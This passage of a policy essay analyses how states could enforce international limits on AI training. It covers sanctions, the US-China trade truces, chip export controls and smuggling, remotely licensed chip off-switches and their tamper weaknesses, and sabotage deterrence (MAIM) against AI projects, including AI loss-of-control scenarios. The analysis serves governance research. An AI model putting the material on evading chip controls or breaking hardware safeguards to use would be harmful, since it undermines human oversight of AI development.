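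In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that many of the tariffs were illegal, and Trump then imposed a flat global tariff of 10%, according to Geo News' *France says EU has the tools to hit back at Trump*. A state that broke AI limits might reasonably hope that the courts would strike down sanctions a president had imposed on doubtful legal authority.

The weeks after Geneva are a more encouraging case, and closer to what punishing a breach would involve. American officials accused China of holding back rare-earth licences that it had promised in the truce. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. China objected to American warnings against using AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. In late May, the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. The two sides met in London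 in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted its restrictions by early July.

In this case, each government answered an alleged violation within weeks, using measures it could easily reverse, and the agreement survived. Issue linkage, or punishing a breach in one field with measures in another, worked reasonably well. However, the United States wanted magnet shipments, which it could measure and which China could resume without weakening its security. If the United States instead demanded that China delete a trained model, it could not measure compliance, and China could not comply without weakening its security.

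### Rare earths against export controls

The next exchange began in late September 2025, when the US Commerce Department introduced its Affiliates Rule. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which companies may not send American goods or technology without a licence, which it usually refuses. Listed companies could still buy through unlisted subsidiaries, so the new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations.

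China answered on 9 October with far-reaching export controls of a kind only the United States had attempted before. One would have required companies in any country to get Beijing's permission to export products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth materials, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports. China would have refused licences for military users. Other controls covered battery materials and industrial diamonds.

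Trump then threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025), but he carried out neither threat. On 30 October, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. According to Mondaq's legal summary *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls. The United States also lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, and China suspended a 24% tariff on American goods.

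China kept the licensing system it had set up in April, so it could still slow exports of the seven rare earths without breaking the truce. It also paused the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States that it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. The Business Times credits Chinese mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025.

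The exchange suggests that China can defend itself well against economic pressure from a single country, but it is less clear how China would fare against a broad coalition. The October controls threatened manufacturers everywhere. If the controls had lasted, they might have led other governments to side with the United States, or just as easily to urge both sides to settle.

For AI limits, the content of the bargain matters as much as its speed. The United States temporarily gave up a rule that officials had justified on security grounds and that made its existing restrictions harder to evade. A state that broke AI limits and controlled enough minerals could likewise withhold them to seek relief from punishment.

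The truce also seems to have discouraged American officials from using the powers they kept. As of June 2026, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A committee of several departments had already approved more than 100 additions, including the AI developer DeepSeek, which a State Department official had accused of supporting China's military and trying to get restricted chips through shell companies.

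People familiar with the matter said that the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, held back because he feared escalating tensions. If they are right, he and his colleagues had what they considered evidence of violations, had the legal power to punish them and had decided to do so, but still waited. The rules were American ones that China had never accepted, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a treaty violation. But punishing a treaty violation would carry the same risk that stopped them, Chinese retaliation against the wider economy.

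China was less cautious in at least one case. In June 2026, it put ten American organisations, mostly makers of drones and other military equipment, on its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Small measures of this kind continued throughout the truce.

### The threat over Kimi K3

In July 2026, American officials threatened to punish Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, for how it had trained its model Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July, and technology shares fell because it performed nearly as well as leading American models. About a week after the release, the White House accused Moonshot of "industrial-scale" theft, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

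Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying the abilities of Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He alleged that Moonshot had built a system to do this on a large scale while hiding it. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that he also said the company had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used additional computing power in Thailand. Bessent warned that companies that illegally copied American models could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List.

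On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, adds that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. Beijing was also considering restricting foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation.

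Sanctions would have hurt some American firms and could also have ended the first official talks on AI in more than two years. The consultant Paul Triolo warned in BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) that retaliation could stop both the talks and the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for September, but both went ahead.

The United States had apparently not carried out the threat against Moonshot by late November. In a separate case, it sanctioned five Chinese companies over AI secrets on 19 October. The law firm Steptoe's weekly *Sanctions Update* (2026) says this was the first time a 2023 law on trade secret theft had been used against Chinese companies.

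The main target was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing Google's AI secrets. The other four targets were the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said that nobody had contacted it before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

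The choice of targets fits the view that governments prefer punishments that do them little harm. Zhisuan was a small company with a convicted founder, while investors expected to value Moonshot at about $50 billion and businesses around the world could already use its model. But the strength of the evidence may explain the difference equally well. Prosecutors had proved in court that Ding committed theft, whereas the distillation charge against Moonshot rested on claims that the Chinese government disputed. The American investigation into Moonshot's chips could still lead to sanctions.

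A week after the October sanctions, China published draft rules that would let it bar foreign organisations that had stolen Chinese trade secrets from investing in China or trading with it. Steptoe notes that the draft makes exceptions for Chinese companies with a genuine need to do business with the offender. Such exemptions make a sanction less costly to the country that imposes it, but also less frightening.

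The distillation dispute did not involve a breach of agreed limits. Distillation breaks a company's terms of use, and perhaps American law, but China had never promised to prevent it. A treaty would at least define violations, which would make it harder for China to call enforcement "AI hegemony", the phrase its Commerce Ministry used in July. The dispute is most useful as evidence of what a country risks by imposing sanctions. Under an agreement between the two countries, a quarrel could disrupt talks and inspections worth much more than one September meeting.

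### What happened when the truce ran out?

The suspensions agreed in Busan were due to end on 10 November 2026. Bessent had announced in September that both governments would extend them to 10 January 2027, and they did so formally on 9 November. China continued to suspend its October 2025 rare-earth controls, the 24% tariff and the export ban on the 16 American organisations, and the United States continued to suspend the Affiliates Rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule has not changed and will return in January unless officials act again.

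China's separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to resume later in the month, but on 24 November China suspended it for another two months, until 27 January. It did so even though the United States had just tightened its chip controls on overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the tighter controls violated what the two presidents had agreed, and warned of countermeasures.

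American officials extended the truce even though they were also unhappy with China's conduct. Before the extension, Bessent urged his Chinese counterpart to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said China still had to follow through on farm purchases and rare earths. A former senior official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

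Both governments believed the other had fallen short, but neither brought back its most painful measures. Farrell and Maskin's theory would roughly predict this, since renewed controls would have left both worse off. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the alleged violations were too minor to justify ending a useful deal. Secretly training a forbidden model would be a much more serious violation.

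The short extensions may be meant to maintain the threats. Either government can let a suspension lapse within two months instead of announcing a new punishment, and the other has to consider that possibility. But frequent deadlines also give the two governments more chances to bargain over other issues, and on 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China asked for talks and reserved the right to respond.

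### Who could sanction the United States?

If the United States breached AI limits, the European Union would be the obvious candidate besides China to punish it. The EU has a large market, close trade ties with the United States, and a law written for economic confrontations, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. In force since December 2023, the law lets the EU retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on services, or exclusion from its public contracts, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, values at over two trillion dollars a year.

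The EU has apparently never used the instrument. The best opportunity came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted the EU to consider using it, and Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that even starting the procedure would signal European unity. Trump dropped the threat within days, before the EU had activated the instrument. European preparations may have contributed, but he announced a framework for a deal on Greenland at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. In February the EU still had a suspended package of retaliatory tariffs on more than $106 billion of American goods.

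The voting rules make action difficult. The Council, where the member governments sit, must first determine that coercion has taken place, by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, by Lukas Schaupp, examines 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest episode directly affected only seven members. Using the instrument would therefore have required votes in every case from governments that had suffered little and would bear part of the cost of retaliation.

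Schaupp proposes that the European Commission should decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments control the response. That would probably speed up the decision. But the main constraint is political will, as he and Zurstrassen also argue, and a faster decision would not make any government more willing to confront its main ally.

The instrument would not cover a breach of AI limits, because training a forbidden model is not economic coercion. It might apply later, if the United States threatened tariffs to stop the EU from punishing the breach. Ordinary EU sanctions would cover the breach, but the German Marshall Fund notes that they need the agreement of every member state. The United States could therefore block them by winning over one government.

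The economic cost looks bearable by comparison. IRIS, a French research institute, cites estimates that American tariffs reduced EU growth by around 0.2 percentage points in 2025. It also cites estimates that a further 10% tariff could take off another 0.2 to 0.5% in the medium term, with perhaps twice the effect in Germany. Exports to the United States are only about 3% of EU GDP. If American retaliation cost the EU 0.5% of GDP in total, sanctions with a one-in-ten chance of success would pass the test if American compliance were worth 5% of GDP.

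But these figures leave out the dependencies that would probably worry European governments most. The United States could restrict cloud services, payments or weapons, and many members rely on it for their defence. MacCarthy reports that Washington has already used export controls to decide who can use some American AI models. He thinks this will make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models. It would also be a warning to any country considering sanctions against the United States. Japan and South Korea would have the same fears and even less freedom to act.

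China has shown that it can put pressure on the United States alone, and it does not depend on American protection. Its mineral bans can apply only to exports to the United States, which spares other buyers. But to stop those buyers from reselling to the United States, China would need something like its 0.1% rule, with inspectors and paperwork in European and Japanese factories. An American breach could then burden those countries with a punishment that they had not chosen and whose terms China had set.

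## Is cutting off chips a more credible punishment?

Most of the cost of a broad embargo comes from goods unrelated to AI. The eleven punishers in the made-up case could avoid that cost by stopping only the sale of AI chips. Most of them sell no AI chips, so they would lose nothing directly, and the few that sell them have plenty of other buyers.

The American rules of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies give an idea of what cutting off chips would cost. The investment bank Jefferies expected them to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The higher figure is about 0.2% of American GDP. If a punishment that cost this much had a one-in-three chance of success, it would be worthwhile if compliance were worth at least 0.6% of GDP. For the embargo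 in the earlier example, compliance had to be worth 3%. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no loss of total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips.

The punisher might even profit from cutting off chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that American companies could take over chips in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies had been renting. Farrell and Maskin's penance phase survives renegotiation because the punisher gains from it, and cutting off chips during a shortage has some of the same advantage. But AI limits could themselves end the shortage, because companies that could no longer train larger models might buy fewer chips. Losing Chinese customers would then hurt Nvidia more.

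A chip cutoff can also hurt countries that did not choose to impose it. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, largely to serve Chinese customers. China could still respond to a narrow chip ban by withholding rare earths from every country that joined it.

### Who controls each step?

An AI chip starts as a design. A factory makes the processor by printing the design onto silicon, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Finally, a packaging plant joins the two.

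| Step | Main suppliers | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Huawei and others design AI chips, but weaker ones |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No machines of the most advanced kind |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes advanced chips in limited numbers |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is only starting to make the high-bandwidth kind |
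| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Several Chinese companies |

A government that controls any one of the first four steps can do serious damage, but how quickly depends on the step. If Taiwan stops shipping finished chips, the defector gets fewer chips within weeks. If South Korea stops shipping memory, Chinese chip production slows once stockpiles run out. A ban on lithography machines mostly affects factories that do not exist yet, so it would come too late to punish a breach, though it makes the other bans more damaging.

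The United States also has influence over steps that happen elsewhere. In 2022 it barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that it could do this because TSMC needs equipment from the United States and its allies. The effect on Chinese supply has been large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that this share will fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

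### The chips a defector already has

A ban on sales doesn't remove the chips already in the defector's data centres. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China therefore had the equivalent of around 2 million H100s.

Suppose an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of this. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Training the model in the hypothetical case takes 5 × 10^24 operations, or about 145,000 chip-days.

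| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 20,000 chips (1% of China's stock) | 200,000 chips (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (the MIRI cap) | 29 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 hours |
| 5 × 10^24 (the hypothetical breach) | 145 days | 7 days | 17 hours |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 4 years | 145 days |

These times exclude failed attempts and the experiments that precede a large run. Even so, China could train the model in the hypothetical case on a tiny fraction of the chips it already has, and the other states could not prevent this by stopping chip exports on the first day.

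The MIRI draft would put the chips under inspection, so a defector would have to hide some of them or expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in place shortens breakout time. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories. They keep the chips because people would want to go on using existing AI models.

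A cut-off is more useful against later and larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's sales are about one and a half times everything sold before. A country that had 10% of the world's AI compute and got no new chips would have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. But if AI limits slowed everyone else's purchases, the country would fall behind more slowly.

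Rented chips are an exception, since a punisher can cut off access while the defector is using them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get 24% of their AI compute from data centres abroad, and other estimates range from a fifth to nearly a third. Under the November rules, a foreign data centre needs an American licence to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, and the requirement can cover chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop.

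Within three days of the announcement, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*).

The licence threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could train the model in the hypothetical case in just over six months, so a rule meant to enforce the MIRI cap would need a much lower threshold.

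### How Washington treated the H20 and H200

The United States has changed its mind several times about which chips China may buy. After it banned the most advanced ones in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions that the rules still allowed. The government banned two of these a year later, and Nvidia brought out a third, the H20, in early 2024.

In April 2025, the government began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. China had provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion (dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). The government lifted the restriction in July. In December, President Trump allowed approved Chinese companies to buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

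Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to allow chip sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had also come to think that selling China some good chips might slow its efforts to make its own. It is hard to tell whether the lobbying or this strategic argument mattered more, and a state that broke AI limits could use both to resist a chip cutoff.

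Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that the government set in January 2026:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers.
- Sales to China could not reduce the supply available in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow screening and other compliance procedures.
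- The US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

The tariff gives the government its own reason to keep sales going. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A tariff on the full value would have raised about $600 million.

By then China was the main obstacle. It had begun requiring its own approval for each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s by August. In November, around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, with American licensing policy unchanged, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, but did not say why or for how long.

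The rules on rented chips had come out the day before, after a long delay. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that government departments disagreed. The rules came days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Nvidia reinstated him a week later.

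A government planning a breach could learn from this that Washington can stop chip sales almost overnight, but might allow them again within months if the seller complains. None of these decisions was a response to a breach of an agreement, though, and after a proven breach Nvidia would find it harder to argue that its customer was harmless.

### Substitutes and smuggling

Each cut-off gives the target another reason to find chips elsewhere. Smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide 22% of China's AI compute in 2026. According to one American indictment, a company in Southeast Asia sent servers to China, then showed an inspector dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had only eight such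 inspectors worldwide in 2025, though it expected to have 20 by the end of 2026.

The November rules could make smuggling worse. Industry officials told Mint that some small data centres with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. The United States could then no longer cut off access to those chips by ending rental contracts.

China's own chips have developed more slowly. According to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. DeepSeek tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. It is now using Huawei chips to train its next flagship model, V5, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that China can train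 frontier models without American hardware. Meanwhile, DeepSeek has had to limit how customers use its chatbot to keep enough chips for training.

After four years of controls, the threat of cutting off chips still has force against a country that wants to compete at the frontier, but much less against a small breach. The low estimate in the Hudson testimony is that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so if Huawei's chips trained models as reliably as Nvidia's, one year's production could finish the hypothetical training run in about a day. A lower cap is easier for a country to exceed with its own chips.

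### Using access as a reward

Existing chip controls weaken the threat of a cut-off, because a state cannot threaten to take away chips it already withholds. In the earlier example, the defector would lose 20 units from a cut-off, and an 80% chance of that loss was enough to deter a breach worth 10. Suppose the defector has already lost 15 of those 20 units to existing controls. A breach would then put only the other 5 at risk, and an 80% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 4, which is too little to deter the breach.

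The United States could restore the threat by lifting its controls when China accepted the AI limits. China would then have the full 20 units to lose. But China could use every chip it bought to break the limits later, and a government that planned to do so could buy as many as possible first.

Renting would avoid this problem, because the chips would stay in other countries. Miller mentions in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that, before the November rules, some analysts had argued that rented access could give the United States leverage if China came to depend on it. By closing most of this access without asking for anything in return, Washington gave up a threat it might have wanted later, but it could now offer to restore access in negotiations.

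Whether Beijing would want the offer is less clear. Chinese companies are short of chips, yet their government left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to reduce China's dependence on the United States. A promise to end that dependence on good terms would appeal more to Alibaba than to the officials who decide.

### Cutting off the United States

If the United States broke the limits, it could still design chips, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle stop it from getting them made. They would find this very difficult. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers. ASML's machines contain American parts. Washington has used these ties to restrict what both companies sell to China, and it could use them again to protect its own supply.

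China can withhold minerals but has no advanced chips that the United States needs. It could interrupt Taiwan's exports only by force, such as a blockade, and would itself suffer badly. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

The American stock is also far larger. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so the American share would be around 11 million. One percent of that share could complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the MIRI cap, in under four weeks. An agreement that relied on chip cut-offs would therefore threaten China much more than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would surely object.

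### Chips that other states can switch off

Some researchers have proposed an arrangement that would treat both countries alike and also reach chips a defector already has. Finke describes a scenario in which the members of an agreement hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop another's AI development by withholding its key. Finke credits the idea to Aarne and Petrie and to earlier work by Scher and Thiergart. The MIRI draft also calls for tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, at first to distinguish training from running existing models.

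In a typical design, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a short message carrying the digital signatures of other members. Each licence covers a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip needs a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version by James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each checking the licence separately. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another version puts a single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but fails completely if someone defeats it.

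With such a switch, the defector's chips stop when their licences expire and stay off until the other governments act, whereas an embargo leaves it unpunished until they act. The number of members who must refuse a new licence to block it then matters a great deal. Suppose that each of the eleven punishers has a 20% chance of refusing after a breach, and a 1% chance of refusing for an unrelated reason when there has been no breach.

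| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance that they stop after a breach | Chance that they stop without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 38% | 0.02% |

If one refusal is enough, even reluctant punishers are a strong deterrent, but an innocent member would lose its chips at about one renewal in ten. Requiring two refusals looks like a better compromise. But the calculation assumes that the eleven decide independently, and a major power could pressure all of them at once.

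The members would still have to decide when to switch the chips back on, and the defector could bargain over the timing. The defector would also hold keys to the punishers' chips and could refuse to renew their licences in return. A government that feared advanced AI might prefer this mutual cutoff to in-kind retaliation, because both sides would stop developing AI instead of racing. But if the switch also stopped existing AI services, companies on both sides would want a settlement within days. The punishment would be easier to sustain if the switch blocked only large training runs.

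None of these designs is ready to use. Most require on-chip metering of computation, which Ansari classes as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to become widespread. Even simple location tracking for chips was still only a proposal in the US Congress in November 2026.

Older chips would have no switch. If chip sales kept growing at the present rate, these older chips would make up less than 3% of the world's AI compute after four years. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of uncontrolled chips, and a defector might need only a few thousand.

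Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That may be enough for verification, but it is a serious weakness in an off-switch, because a defector could break the seals and restart its chips, and the others would still have to decide whether to punish it.

Governments have good reasons to refuse such a switch even if it works. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Beijing reportedly worried that the H200 might have hidden vulnerabilities because it passed through the United States (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). A government that already distrusts ordinary chips is unlikely to accept ones that foreigners can openly disable.

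Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would lock down if the two processors disagreed. They think this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Neither bloc could secretly permit forbidden training under this arrangement, but either could still stop the other's chips in a trade dispute or at the start of a war by making its own processor disagree.

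A likely compromise would exempt military computers from the switch. That would make it easier for governments to sign, but 20,000 exempt chips could train the hypothetical case's model in a week.

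## Can sabotage or force be threatened credibly?

A state that has no agreed way to switch off a defector's chips might try to disable them without permission. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes it as probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of a race for superintelligence leading to war.

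*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons so fast that its rivals could never catch up, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. In this argument, rivals could not rely on the country's promises, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start.

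The responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The milder responses let a state show that it is serious while its rival can still back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think a basic version of MAIM needs no treaty, because states already have the means and the motive. But the same threat could also help enforce AI limits.

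### Why the threat might be credible

Unlike most sanctions, sabotage could take effect within the weeks or months that a large training run lasts, and one capable state could carry it out alone. Few exporters would lose sales, so few would lobby for an exemption.

Sabotage also reduces the danger itself, whereas sanctions only penalize the state that creates it. In the earlier illustrative example, the punisher would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, and the defector's programme had a 20% chance of causing one. Sabotage that halved this chance would be worth 100 units to the punisher. If the punisher would also lose 1,000 units in a war with the defector, it would gain from sabotage as long as this raised the chance of war by less than 10 percentage points. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at only 2% would accept an increase of up to 1 point. Fear of AI therefore makes a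 threat of sabotage more credible, although it makes a threat to resume development less credible.

Renegotiation is also less of a problem for an attack than for an embargo, which punishers can call off at any time. An attack is over quickly and nobody can take it back, so the defector has to strike its bargain between the discovery of the breach and the attack.

However, any retaliation would fall mainly on the state that attacked, while all the other punishing states would share the benefit of the attack. Perhaps two or three of the eleven punishing states in the hypothetical case could disable a major power's data centres, and each would prefer that one of the others do it.

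### Stopping a breach and deterring one

A government might go ahead with an AI project even if it expected sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue, in an objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try.

Suppose a successful breach is worth 10 to the defector, and that if sabotage stops it, the defector loses only the 1 it has spent. The defector will hold back only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. If a defector stopped by sabotage would also have its chips cut off, losing another 20, that threshold falls to about 32%. Sabotage therefore deters much better when combined with further punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less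 for research, and that its defiance would justify harsher measures.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers who notice interference can restore an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this never stopped development. He admits the sample is small.

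Sabotage could be valuable under an agreement even if it only caused a delay. Gan estimated that a year into a pause, a weaker follower that cheated would need 8.6 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If the leader found out after seven months, it would have about seven weeks left. Sabotage that set the follower back by six months would extend that to more than seven months, and slower measures might start to work in that time.

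But sabotage has to come before the training run ends. In the made-up case, the inspectors found a finished model, and destroying the data centre would not destroy every copy of it. With 20,000 chips, the run would have taken only a week, and few governments could discover it, debate an attack and carry one out in that time. Sabotage is a more realistic threat against much larger runs that last for months.

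### Escalation between nuclear powers

The defector can threaten to retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more provocative. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

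A US threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe, since the United States would lose far more than the data centre was worth. But it could retaliate in lesser ways, and China could respond in turn. The United States might also mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that the victim's reaction would depend on how far its armed forces relied on the AI under attack.

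Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. If states race without rules, they may attack each other anyway, with less warning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that a race would also make nuclear escalation more likely, but cannot say whether racing or deterrence is riskier. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

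The comparison with a race is less persuasive once states have agreed on AI limits. A state deciding whether to attack a violator could instead impose sanctions, cut off its chip supply or pardon it, and none of these carries much risk of nuclear war.

### Red lines and visibility

A threat to attack works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. Companies could hand over a little more of the research to AI each month, so there might never be an obvious moment to attack. Abecassis also fears that recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

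They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have said that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where Russia is discouraged even though it is unsure what would get one shot down. These are good examples, but everyone would notice a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace, while an AI company might attract no attention if it automated another tenth of its research.

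AI limits would supply a clear line, such as the training cap in the MIRI draft. But many existing models already exceed that cap, so bombing a data centre for crossing it would seem absurd. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that red lines become less closely connected to the real danger as they become more concrete. Abecassis would still draw the line early, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, because other states could monitor this. That seems right for triggering inspections or sanctions, but force would be harder to justify at such an early stage.

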